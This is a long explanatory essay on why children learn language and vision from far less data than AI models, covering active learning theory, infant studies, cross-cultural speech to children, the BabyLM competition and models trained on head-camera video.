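A toddler can drop a cup to see what it does, or point at it and wait to hear its name. A language model in pretraining only reads whatever text comes next. Researchers call a learner active if it picks its own next sample, and interactive if someone responds to what it does. If a child's samples teach more because the child or a parent picked them, then the words a child hears and the words a model reads are not the same kind of sample, and the second premise of the argument fails. Picking good samples has little to do with hardware, but it also doesn't help a learner get more out of a given sample.

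### What choosing can save

The computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, starts from a problem like this one. A machine accepts metal rods up to some length under a metre and rejects longer ones, and a learner wants to find that limit to within a millimetre. A passive learner watches the machine sort rods of random lengths. After about 1,000 rods, the longest accepted rod and the shortest rejected one differ by about 2 millimetres on average, so a guess halfway between them is usually close enough. An active learner chooses which lengths to test, starting with 50 centimetres. If the machine accepts that rod, the learner tries 75 centimetres next. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests shrink it to less than a millimetre, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

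| Precision | Random rods | Chosen rods | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 100 | 100 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 part in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 part in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 50,000 |

The ratio grows as the target gets stricter, while a head start like Ben's with the birds matters less. The active learner gains only by avoiding tests whose results it could have predicted, and it interprets verdicts no better than the passive learner does. After a hundred random rods, a passive learner can predict the next verdict about 98% of the time, so it learns almost nothing from the next rod.

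Someone who already knows the limit can teach it with even fewer samples, by showing the learner one rod just below the limit and one just above. The learner can then locate the limit as precisely from these two rods as from a thousand chosen at random.

### When choosing saves little

Now suppose that the machine rejects only rods whose length falls within one 1-millimetre band. There are 1,000 such bands, and each accepted rod rules out only one, so the learner should expect to test about 500 rods, however cleverly it chooses. If the band is 10 centimetres wide, it takes about ten random tests to find a rejected rod and about ten more to locate each edge. If a teacher shows the learner one rejected rod, the learner can skip the search for the band and only has to locate its edges.

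Dasgupta's general measure, ρ, covers both machines. Of all the pairs of rules the learner still has to tell apart, ρ is the fraction that the best available test is sure to eliminate, whatever the answer. The number of answers needed grows roughly as 1/ρ. The value of ρ is a half for the length limit and about a thousandth for the narrow band, so choosing the tests saves almost no answers for the narrow band.

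Learning word meanings is more like learning the narrow band than the length limit. Knowing what "cup" means tells a child almost nothing about what "ibex" means, so no question can halve the number of words left to learn. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that word meanings make up nearly all of what an adult knows about a language, so the largest savings from choosing questions are probably unavailable for most of what a child learns about language.

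A second limit is that Dasgupta's learner reduces only the number of rods it tests on the machine. It picks rods from a pile and can't order one cut to size, so the pile must still contain about 1,000 rods for millimetre precision. The data gap is likewise measured in all the words a child hears, including those the child ignores. Focusing on the most useful words saves effort, but it can't reduce the number of words heard below what an equally good learner would need if it used them all. A child can get below that number only by changing what other people say.

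A learner can also exploit natural clusters in unlabelled data, as Dasgupta describes in a later survey, *Two faces of active learning*. A child who has watched many dogs may need to hear the word "dog" only a few times, having already formed the category. In that case the child needs few labelled examples but a lot of other experience.

Wrong answers reduce the advantage too. An early wrong answer sends the rod-tester into the wrong half of the range, and every later test is wasted. Repeating each test protects against occasional errors, but this takes many more repeats if the machine is least reliable near the limit, where most of the tests fall. Finding the best question can also take an enormous amount of computation. Dasgupta calls his general procedure "hopelessly intractable" and uses it only to prove that a small number of answers is enough.

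### What infants look at

Babies can't ask questions, but they can look away. *The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) studied infants aged seven and eight months. In the first experiment, each infant saw up to 42 animated boxes, one at a time. Each box repeatedly revealed either a toy or nothing. In some boxes the toy always appeared, in others it never did, and in the rest it appeared a fixed fraction of the time. A statistical model learned each box's pattern from the same events and gave a probability to every event before it happened. The researchers used that probability to calculate how surprising the event was, in the same way that a language model's loss is calculated.

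Infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. The events that held their attention best carried about 1.25 bits, meaning the model had assigned them a probability of about 42%. The effect was weak in the first experiment and barely reached significance (p = 0.049). It was stronger in the second, which used three boxes at once. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites similar preferences in older children and adults.

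This is a sensible way to allocate attention, because a very predictable event carries little information and a very surprising one may come from a process with no pattern to learn. But Kidd and her colleagues measured looking rather than learning, and the infants could stop watching but had no influence over which event came next. The result explains how babies might save effort, but it provides little evidence about why they need so few words to learn a language.

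### Learning from someone who responds

A baby's babbling influences what the baby experiences next. In *Social interaction shapes babbling*, Goldstein, King and West (2003) told mothers how to react to their 8-month-olds' sounds. Some mothers smiled, moved closer and touched the baby as soon as it made a sound. Others did the same things when the experimenters told them to, whatever their own baby was doing. The babies who got immediate responses began to make more complex, speech-like sounds. Each group had only 15 mothers, according to KSL, a US news site.

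The mothers in that experiment taught by touch and expression, while those in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008) spoke to their 9.5-month-old babies, either in response to babbling or at unrelated times. According to the review *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, babies who heard vowels in response produced more vowels, and those who heard words with alternating consonants and vowels produced more syllables of that kind. Babies who heard speech at unrelated times did not pick up its patterns. Counting the words each group heard would give about the same result for both, although only the first group learned from what it heard.

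*Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) is the best-known evidence that a live person matters when infants learn speech sounds. American 9-month-olds attended twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks, in which Mandarin speakers read to them, played with them, made eye contact and used their names. The infants heard about 33,000 syllables on average, roughly what a child in the Denver recordings hears from adults in two days. The researchers then tested whether the infants noticed a change between two Mandarin consonants that English lacks. The ten who finished were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for eleven who had attended the same sessions in English and 50% for guessing. Other infants who heard the same speakers on DVD, with or without the picture, showed no measurable learning.

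The Mandarin group did about as well as infants raised in Taiwan, which suggests high sample efficiency. But young infants can distinguish the sounds of every language, and this ability fades between 6 and 12 months. The sessions may have restored the fading ability, which should take less data than building one from nothing. The group was also small, with only ten infants. *Quantifying sources of variability in infancy research* reports that when 67 laboratories jointly tested whether babies prefer baby-directed speech, they found an effect about half the average size in the earlier literature.

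Later work suggests that a live speaker may help infants learn in ways other than supplying better data. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes an experiment in which infants learned more from foreign-language videos when they watched with another baby, who knew no more of the language than they did. The researchers concluded that company raises an infant's arousal and that arousal improves learning. Conboy et al. (2015) discuss the related social gating hypothesis, which holds that social contact determines whether infants learn from the speech they hear.

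If that is right, the live speaker helps children overcome a weakness that language models don't have. A post by the CoLa Reading Group makes the more general point that social input helps children absorb what they hear, while models absorb their data without it. The DVD result therefore can't explain why models need so much text. It suggests that some of the speech children hear is useless to them, so they may be learning from even less than the word counts imply.

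### Rowland's framework

*Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026; online 2025) brings these ideas together in a constructivist framework, in which children build their knowledge of language from what they hear and do. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' summary, *Brains over Bots* (2025), the framework attributes children's speed mainly to how they learn from information rather than how much of it they get. Children explore with their hands and mouths, crawl towards new toys, point at things that interest them, and combine signals from several senses with responses from other people. Their growing social, cognitive and motor skills keep changing what they can learn from.

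The institute adds that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At the Denver average of 4.5 million words a year, that is about 410 billion words, close to the size of GPT-3's training text, so the figure is just the raw data gap expressed in years.

The framework is a guide for building theories of how children acquire language, and it doesn't estimate how much data each factor saves. Children differ from models in all the ways it lists at once, so comparing them can't show which differences matter. Some may matter less than they seem to. For example, blind children develop nearly normal vocabularies, which suggests this is true of sight.

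### Children whom adults rarely address

The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech* reports that Tseltal children say their first words at about the same age as Western children. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, analysed day-long recordings of ten children aged from two months to three years. According to Foushee and Srinivasan, people spoke directly to the children for about 3.6 minutes an hour, and the children overheard another 21 minutes. *Early language experience in a Papuan community* puts the Tseltal figure for directed speech at about a third of the North American one. If responses to the child explained most of the gap, children who get fewer of them should be far behind.

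Other communities talk to children even less. Toddlers in a Yucatec Mayan village heard 55 utterances an hour directed at them, compared with 605 for toddlers in Chicago. Cristia et al. (2019) observed a community where people spend less than a minute of each daylight hour talking to a child under four. Children in these communities still grow up speaking their languages.

The shortfall may be smaller than the averages suggest. Tseltal children hear speech directed to them mostly in the mornings, when it peaks at nearly four times the usual rate, so they may learn much of their language from a short, intense burst each day. Toddlers can also learn words by overhearing. In *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video*, 64 toddlers learned a new word more often when they watched an adult say it to another adult than when the adult addressed them, both in person and on video.

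But early milestones are a weak test. Peute and Casillas note in *Early consonant production in Tseltal and Yélî Dnye* that some of the evidence from Tseltal and from Yélî Dnye, the language of Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, rests on measures such as the onset of babbling, which vary little with a child's surroundings. Vocabulary depends more on what children hear. Among the Yucatec children, the amount of speech directed to them at age two predicted their vocabulary almost a year later, while the amount they overheard did not. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* describes an experiment in which parents learned to notice what interested their 12-month-olds and talk about it. In poorer families, the children of trained parents then added words faster.

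### Children who repeat themselves

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern accepts that active learning could in theory explain the whole data gap, because it can exponentially reduce the data a learner needs. He doubts that it does, because children don't choose their data well. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and when they explore a game or a computer they seem to act largely at random, where an adult would plan. As a child, Gwern spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit of a video game because he loved the sound effect, and he questions what his brain could have learned from the 5,000th repetition.

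The first few dozen repetitions may have been more useful than they look. Kidd and colleagues, reviewing older work, explain that infants prefer a familiar sight to a new one while they are still encoding it. A two-year-old who asks for the same story every night may still be working out some of its sentences. Unfinished learning can't explain 5,000 jumps into a pit, but one boy's favourite joke isn't good evidence about how children generally choose words, toys and questions.

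Gwern also argues that children have no special gift for learning languages from little data. He says that an adult who studied for hours a day would not need 18 years to reach native proficiency, and that children seem to do better mainly because they put in the time and don't mind being embarrassed. But the adult has a large head start from already knowing a language.

### How much of the gap this could explain

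None of these experiments measures how many ordinary words a responsive word is worth, but the differences between communities make very large values unlikely. In the North American homes that Bergelson and colleagues studied, about 65% of adult speech was directed to children. In the Tseltal village, about 15% of all the speech that children heard was directed to them. If a directed word taught as much as ten words of ordinary text, the speech in the North American homes would be worth about seven times its word count, and the speech in the Tseltal village about twice.

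For directed speech to explain the whole 25,000-fold gap between a recent model and a literate 20-year-old, each directed word would have to be worth about 38,000 ordinary ones. A Tseltal child who heard the same total number of words would then learn at less than a quarter of the North American rate. The early milestones show no such delay, and although they are a weak test, they would probably have revealed one that large.

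Choice probably reduces the input a learner needs more for rare words. A child in the Denver recordings would hear a word that occurs once per million words only about every 80 days, but a child who sees an ibex can point at it and hear its name at once. Older children and adults can ask about anything they have heard of, and they choose most of what they read. Developers give models some of the same benefit, though, when they filter training text.

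A reasonable guess is that choosing what to learn and learning from other people make children two to ten times more sample-efficient at learning language. That would explain at most one of the roughly four and a half orders of magnitude in the 25,000-fold gap. Small language models allow a more direct test, because a researcher can give one of them ordered lessons or a teacher's corrections and keep everything else the same.

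## Language models trained on a child's amount of text

Researchers can remove the data gap by training a machine on no more words than a child hears. They start a network from random parameters, give it 10 million or 100 million words of text and test what it learns. At the Denver average, a child hears 10 million words in a little over two years and would need about 22 years to hear 100 million. If these models did as well as children, the trillions of words used to train frontier models might be needed only for breadth of knowledge. Where they do worse, the amount of text can't be the reason.

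### The BabyLM competition

Much of this work centres on the BabyLM competition, which has run every year since 2023 and scores its entries on a shared set of tests. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which had four tracks. The Strict track allowed 100 million words and the Strict-Small track 10 million. The Multimodal track added images, and the new Interaction track let a model learn from a larger "teacher" model. Entrants could choose their own text, but the organisers supplied 100 million words for the Strict track: 29 million of conversation with children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles, 15 million of simple encyclopedia articles and 9 million of other conversation.

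At first the limit applied only to the size of the training text, so a model could be trained on the same 10 million words hundreds of times. In 2024 the organisers noticed that more passes over the text gave better scores, so in 2025 they capped training at ten passes, which is 100 million words for Strict-Small and 1 billion for the other tracks, counting repeats. They accepted that people may keep learning from memories, but thought it implausible that a child would get dozens or hundreds of exposures to the same text. They also wanted to reduce the advantage of teams with more computing power.

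Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that even ten passes over the training text are generous, because a child hears each sentence only once. The sound does reach the ear only once, but nobody knows how often the brain goes back over a sentence, so any limit on repetition meant to match a child's is a guess.

### How a minimal pair works

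BabyLM's best-known test is BLiMP, which consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in one point of grammar, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, calculated by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive token. For example, if a model gives "likes" a probability of 2% after "Mary" and "like" 0.1%, and gives the remaining words about the same probabilities in both sentences, the grammatical sentence is about 20 times more probable. Guessing would score 50%.

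The human baseline comes from 20 paid adults, who each judged 335 of the 67,000 pairs. Individual judgements were right about 90% of the time, and the group's combined judgements 96%. Bazin and colleagues consider an adult baseline reasonable because studies find that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. At the Denver average, a child would have heard 22 million by that age. The test is easier for a model in one respect, because it shows each ungrammatical sentence beside a correct version, and people can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without one.

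The competition's other tests cover everyday knowledge, keeping track of objects as they move between boxes, and forming the past tense of invented verbs. Some measure how closely a model resembles people, for example whether the words it predicts poorly are the ones that people read slowly.

### Scores over the rounds

Bazin and colleagues report these BLiMP scores for the competition's winners and for GPT-2, a standard 2019 design that predicts each word from the words before it.

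| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 66% | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 81% | 86% |
| Winners on language tasks, 2025 | 71% | 77% |

The 81% used here for GPT-BERT is from their text. Their table prints 71%, but that would put GPT-BERT behind the 2023 winner, and they call it the best-scoring model. The cap on repetition may explain the lower scores in 2025, but the organisers also rewrote their testing software that year and chose the winners on a range of tests, not just BLiMP. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best English score of 80.75% on 6 May, when the 2026 round was still in progress.

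GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word, as GPT-2 does, and to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. With 10 million words it did better than GPT-2 with 100 million. The benefit of the training method itself is smaller than this comparison suggests, because two thirds of the supplied text was also replaced with two other collections, and in 2024 there was no limit on passes through the text. Only about a tenth of the words in the resulting mixture were speech to children.

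Training on far more text would not have raised the BLiMP scores much. Charpentier and colleagues report that some of the 2025 models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. The gap between machines and people at equal data is therefore small on BLiMP.

### Where child-scale models fail

The gap is much larger for other skills. To turn "The dog that can't swim is barking" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A learner following the wrong rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, would say "Can't the dog that swim is barking?" The two rules give the same result in simple sentences, so researchers who trained networks on about 10 million words of conversation with children tested them on sentences where the rules differ. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, followed the correct rule 26% of the time, and an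 older type of network did so 15% of the time.

More text on this scale doesn't fix the problem. In the 2026 study of binding and related grammar, models formed questions about as badly after training on 50 million words as after 10 million. Many linguists think children hear too few revealing sentences to work out such rules from the evidence, and so must be born with a preference for the right kind of rule. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the child-scale models haven't refuted this view, but haven't proved it either, because another learner without inborn grammar might still succeed.

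Child-scale models also fail to learn reliably from examples in a prompt. The organisers of BabyLM wanted to replace some of their tests, which require further training, with prompting, but found that this doesn't work for models trained on so little data. They cite evidence that the circuits behind in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The lower figure is about 1.9 billion words, or roughly 85 times what a child in the Denver recordings hears by age five. A five-year-old can pick up the rules of a new game from an explanation and a couple of demonstrations, so this is a much bigger difference between children and models than a few points on BLiMP.

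### Lessons, teachers and pictures

Many entrants have tried to make the text more like a child's experience by putting it in a helpful order, a technique called curriculum learning. Sorting text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity has not consistently improved scores. Frank notes that ordering it by the age of the child addressed hasn't helped either, and parents don't generally tune their speech so finely to a child's level.

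Methods that adjust to the model's own errors do better. The 2025 Strict-Small winner for language tasks repeatedly hid the words it was currently worst at predicting. This resembles active learning, because the learner's state determines what it practises. Its combined score on language tasks was 58.3, one point above the best GPT-BERT model the organisers had trained under the same cap.

The Interaction track tested a simple form of learning from a responsive adult. In the organisers' example, a GPT-2 student wrote the second half of a passage, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote it to be more grammatical and relevant, and the student trained on the corrected version. The student scored 54.1 on the combined language tasks, while a GPT-2 trained only on the corpus scored 55.4. GPT-2 scored 49.1 with 10 million words, so ten times as much text raised its score by about 6 points. If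 the teacher had made each word as useful as ten ordinary ones, the student should have gained several points, but it gained none. The winning entry, a storytelling model whose teacher graded its stories for coherence, readability and creativity, scored 54.4.

This is weak evidence about parents. The teacher responded only to text and had no information about what the student was paying attention to, because a language model reading a passage has nothing to point at. The mothers in Goldstein and colleagues' study taught by smiling and touching at the right moment.

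Pictures haven't helped much in this setting either. In the Multimodal track, half of the 100 million words were image captions with their images. The organisers' two models scored 55.8 and 54.7 on the language tasks, about the same as GPT-2 with text alone. No entry beat the organisers' models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored 49.0. The design may be part of the problem. The organisers supplied images already processed by an existing vision network, and one group of researchers argued that this may hold the models back. For 2026, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists only the two English text tracks and a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

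### Speech to children as training text

Adults speak to children in short, repetitive sentences, which might help a learner learn from fewer words. Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank tested this in 2024 in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* Their results suggested that speech to children alone was less useful than BabyLM's mixture of speech, stories and other text, but they say they couldn't tell why from the study.

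Later comparisons disagree. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. In the study that covered binding, models tested on harder points of grammar scored 65% after training on 10 million words of mostly spoken language and 49% after training on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues infer from these mixed results that children and language models learn in different ways. They reason that children learn from speech, so speech should suit a model that learns as a child does. This inference is shaky because it assumes that speech to children is especially useful to them, which the evidence from Tseltal and other communities leaves in doubt.

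Researchers can also train a separate model on the language used in each child's home. *Baby Scale* used recordings from 20 families and found that models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families could differ by several points on a grammar test. These differences correlated with features such as the variety of sentence structures. But the models' predictions were no better than word frequency at explaining which words the children learned first. GPT-BERT, which was very successful in the competition, did no better than GPT-2 on the grammar test after training on all 20 families' speech. Its method may help only with more text or a different kind of text.

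*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* matched the amounts more strictly, training 144 models on samples of 100,000 words from the homes of 16 children. Each model predicted new speech from its own child's home better than speech from other homes, by 0.77 bits per word on average. About 95% of this advantage came from the 6% of test words that were missing from the model's training text, which would include names, household terms and transcription errors. No home's speech was clearly better for learning grammar, as grammar scores varied much less between children than between random samples and training runs.

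The same paper compares GPT-2 with a program that only counts sequences of up to five words. With 100,000 words of recorded home speech, the counting program predicted new text better. GPT-2 overtook it somewhere between 400,000 and 1.6 million words, depending on how carefully the researchers tuned its training. A child in the Denver recordings hears a million words in less than three months, so toddlers have heard far more than this crossover amount before they say their first words. The comparison still shows how little a standard network learns from a very small sample, because it starts with no expectations about language.

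### Why later words come faster for children

The studies so far compare learners at one amount of data. Frank's study of accelerating word learning compares how their returns change as the data grows. Psychologists often describe a word as a bucket. Each time a child hears "cup", a drop falls into the bucket for "cup", and the child learns to say the word when the bucket is full. In the simplest version every drop is the same size. Frank's "accelerating accumulator" lets the drops get bigger as the child gets older:

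odds of saying a word = (child's efficiency ÷ word's difficulty) × (age ÷ 18 months)^κ

The odds are the probability that the child says the word divided by the probability that the child doesn't, and the efficiency term includes a constant for hours awake. The exponent κ (kappa) measures acceleration. A κ of 1 means no acceleration, because the amount adults say changes little as children age from 8 to 36 months in the four sets of recordings Frank checked. The table is for a word that a child has a 1% chance of saying at 18 months.

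| Age | If κ is 1 | If κ is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1% | 1% |
| 24 months | 1.3% | 24% |
| 36 months | 2% | 98% |

The five datasets cover 953 American, 792 Norwegian and 96 Japanese children, whose parents filled in a standard checklist of words at least three times. The estimates of κ, from 10.6 to 13.3, hardly changed when Frank removed the easiest or the hardest words, or added children with only two checklists. A model with κ fixed at 1 fitted far worse. Its estimates of the age at which children learn the words ranged from 5 months to 254 months (21 years), although the children were no older than three.

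Frank then combined each word's typical age of learning with its frequency in recorded speech to children. Children needed fewer hearings to learn the words they learned later, and this held within nouns, verbs and function words separately. He assumed that children hear an average of 561,000 words a month, about 50% more than in the Denver recordings. A lower figure would reduce every count of hearings but would not affect κ, which depends only on age.

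The comparison used GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, trained on up to 24 million words, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. Frank tracked how the loss on each checklist word fell as the amount of text grew. On a logarithmic scale this gives an S-shaped curve, whose steepness is in the same units as κ. He first measured the steepness while training a single model on repeated passes through the full text. Children don't hear all their past language again, so he also trained 180 separate models on 18 amounts of text, from half a million words upwards. Both methods gave a steepness near 1.

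The models' overall progress followed a scaling law, L = E + B/D^β, where L is the loss, D is the amount of text, E is the loss that no amount of text can remove, and B and β are fitted constants, with β at about 0.32. Each doubling of the text therefore removed about a fifth of the remaining avoidable loss, at every size. For children, the equivalent share rose with age. To check whether the different estimation methods had caused this contrast, Frank applied the models' method to the children's data. In two of the American datasets, κ was still about 8 and 10.

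These results have several limits:

- **Parents' reports:** the checklists record what parents say their children say. A child's growing willingness and physical ability to speak would raise the numbers even if its understanding grew steadily, and a text model has no equivalent of learning to pronounce a word.
- **Counting from birth:** κ depends on when the clock starts. If the first year taught children nothing about words, a true exponent of 5, counted from the first birthday, would look like 15 at 18 months and 10 at 24 months. The true acceleration could be about half the fitted value, but that would still be far above 1.
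- **No intervention:** Frank only fitted curves, so the cause of the acceleration is open. Most children had only a few checklists, so the exponents for individual children are also unreliable.
- **One kind of model:** the networks were all GPT-2 models far too small in data to learn from a prompt. Frank notes that rapid word learning may appear in models trained specifically for it.

A large κ means that a child's advantage over the models grows over the first three years. If the brain simply got ten times as much from every word as GPT-2 does, from birth onwards, children would be ahead of the models at every age, but κ would be 1 for both. Frank offers two explanations for the growing advantage, a maturing brain and known words that help with learning new ones. Earlier modelling that he cites counts somewhat against the second. It found that words helping each other can change the timing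 of vocabulary growth, but can't create acceleration that the spread of word difficulties doesn't already produce. His own proposal is broader, since it includes grammar and guesses about what a speaker means.

### What equal data holds constant

When a language model trains on about as many words as a child encounters, the quantity of text can't explain any difference in how well they learn. If the child still does better, the reason could be richer data, inherited knowledge, a larger network, repeated processing of the same data or a better learning algorithm. The winning models in the BabyLM competition have roughly 30 million to 120 million parameters, far fewer than the brain has synapses. The current rules let a model go through its text up to ten times, and nobody knows how many times a child's brain reprocesses what it hears.

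Researchers can change some of these conditions one at a time in machines but not in children. The competition's results show that the training objective and the network's architecture matter a great deal at a fixed number of words. The results provide less evidence about network size and repetition, because small networks usually suit small datasets under standard training and the rules now limit the number of passes through the data. The competition doesn't test how much a machine could learn from the same words with unlimited computation.

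The word limit is also less strict than it looks. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) raised their score in the 2026 multilingual track by 11 points over their baseline, partly by having a large language model summarise and translate the English text that the organisers supplied. Their model ranked first when they submitted it. The larger model had learned to do this from a huge amount of text, none of which counts towards the limit. The same is true of the teachers in the Interaction track. A child's parents also know far more than the child, so some help of this kind is fair, but a score achieved with it doesn't measure what an algorithm can learn from 100 million words alone.

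A model's failure on a child's amount of text is also specific to its training settings. Feng and Frank tried seven alternatives to their standard settings at several amounts of text, and the standard settings were never the best. In 14 of 20 cases, the best settings were those that discouraged memorisation most strongly and made 40 passes over the text instead of 20. So a model that does badly on a child's amount of text shows that one network with one set of settings needed more data. A model that succeeded without borrowed knowledge would be more informative, because it would show that its algorithm can learn from that much text starting from random parameters.

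## Seeing: models trained on a child's or a chick's visual experience

Even when a language model trains on as many words as a child hears, the child has much more than a transcript to learn from. Vision allows a closer match, because a head-mounted camera records roughly what a child sees and a network can train on the recording. Researchers can also control everything a newborn animal sees from the moment it first opens its eyes.

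### Recording what a child sees

Infants and toddlers usually turn their heads towards what they are looking at. According to *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), about 80% of their gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of a head camera's picture, so the video is a fair record of what they see.

Most models trained on such video have used one of two collections, SAYCam or BabyView. For SAYCam, three children wore a camera for about two hours a week from roughly 6 to 32 months of age, and *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports 478 hours of recordings. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) point out in *The BabyView dataset* that all three were the first children of academics, that the pictures are often blurred, and that the narrow view hides the children's hands. The hands matter because they gradually replace faces in what infants see, according to a 2016 study cited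 in *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). BabyView, Long and colleagues' own collection, has 868 hours from 31 families, filmed with a much taller view. That is still a small sample of childhood, averaging 28 hours per child, or about three days awake.

Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained networks on SAYCam's video without the sound. The training was self-supervised, so the networks learned from the images themselves and not from human labels. A network can learn, for example, that frames close together in time usually show the same things. The researchers tested what the networks had learned using labelled frames in 26 categories from the recordings of one child, Sam.

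Long and colleagues describe this study, and a 2024 follow-up by Orhan and Lake, as having had intermediate success. Networks trained on a child's visual experience do much worse than similar ones trained on curated collections such as ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Networks trained on BabyView improved with more hours of recordings but still scored below those trained on curated data, and the gap was larger in vision than in language. These scores don't show whether the recordings are too few and too poor or whether current methods can't cope with a child's everyday views.

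### Learning words from one child's video

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of Sam's recordings to teach a model what words refer to. The training data paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances that Sam heard between 6 and 25 months of age. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and utterance occurred together, and less alike if they didn't. To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four images, and it chose the image whose list was closest to the word's. Guessing would score 25%.

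| Model | Sam's own frames, 22 words | New pictures on a white background, 64 words |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Sam's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances mismatched | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with a random, untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| Classifier trained with category labels | 81.6% | 90.7% |
| CLIP, trained on captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |

CLIP, a similar model, trained on 400 million captioned images, more than 10,000 times the number of utterances in Sam's recordings. On Sam's frames, it scored only 5 points higher than the model trained on those recordings. The gap was probably small partly because CLIP trained on web photographs, which rarely look like a toddler's view of the floor. On ordinary pictures of single objects, CLIP was almost perfect, while the model trained on Sam's recordings scored only 10 points above chance.

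The low score doesn't show that the model learns worse than a toddler, because no children took the test and it is unknown how a toddler would do after so little experience. The 61 hours are about 1% of the time Sam was awake over those months, and the 225,000 tokens of speech are about 3% of what an average child in the Denver recordings would hear. Some test words, such as "pizza" and "kayak", have only three examples in the training data, while "ball" has 481.

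The errors show how much a recording leaves out. People said "hand" mostly when Sam was playing with sand, so the model linked the word to sand. A child gets other evidence, such as an adult holding the child's hand while naming it. Vong and colleagues estimate that one frame with a category label taught a classifier at least as much as seven natural pairings of a frame with speech. An adult who names what a child is pointing at supplies something close to a label, so this is a rare measurement of how much data such help might save. The estimate is consistent with the earlier guess that responsive adults and the child's own choices make children two to ten times more efficient.

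Later studies have tested how far the result depends on one boy and one training method. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data, and found similar results for all three SAYCam children and for several network designs. In *Objects Before Words* (2026), Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues built a bias towards objects into their model, which picks out candidate objects and follows them through the few seconds around each utterance. This helps because parents often name things that are not in view at that moment. The model scored 2.6 points higher than Vong's on a 15-word version of the test.

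The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2025 that a network trained by going over a shuffled recording many times learns too differently from a child to support conclusions about children. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) answers part of this objection with a model that went through a child's recordings once, in order, and still learned what words referred to.

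Brenden Lake, the senior researcher on the 2024 study, told Scientific American that today's models don't need as much input as they get to generalise in meaningful ways. His team's results support this for familiar scenes, but only weakly for pictures unlike anything in the recordings, since the model recognised most of the 64 words in those pictures less than half the time.

### Motion and depth from one child

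Networks have learned other parts of seeing from a child's recordings much more successfully. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict a video frame from one a fraction of a second earlier. The network received all of the earlier frame but only 10% of the later one, in scattered patches. The patches are too few to show what things look like, so the network has to get that from the earlier frame and use the patches to work out how things have moved.

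The researchers then used the trained network for other tasks without giving it any labelled examples. To find the outline of a cup, they shifted one small patch of the cup in the network's input and checked which other parts of the picture the network predicted would move too. To judge depth, they gave the network views from two side-by-side cameras and measured how far each point shifted from one view to the other, since nearer points shift more.

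After training on BabyView, the network judged which of two points was further away with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. It tracked movement about as well as programs trained on labelled data for that one task, and was slightly behind the best program at outlining objects. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child, about 13 days of waking life, did almost as well on most tasks. So did versions that went through that child's video once, in order of age, with the clips shuffled within periods of up to a day.

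The design of the training task mattered a great deal. The network did substantially worse after training on the same video when the researchers hid the same share of both frames. After training on its usual large dataset, V-JEPA2, a leading video model, was nearly perfect on a test of simple physics, such as whether an object moves when a hand pushes it. It did much worse after training on BabyView. These comparisons hold the experience constant, so they are good evidence that a better algorithm can reduce the data a machine needs for this kind of learning.

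They are weaker evidence about the brain. The researchers wrote the procedures that extract depth and outlines, and suggest that evolution may have given children something equivalent. They also compared the network with other programs and not with children, because they assumed people would do nearly perfectly. The model doesn't learn the names or categories of objects, which the models trained on Sam's recordings struggled to learn.

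### Raising chicks with one object

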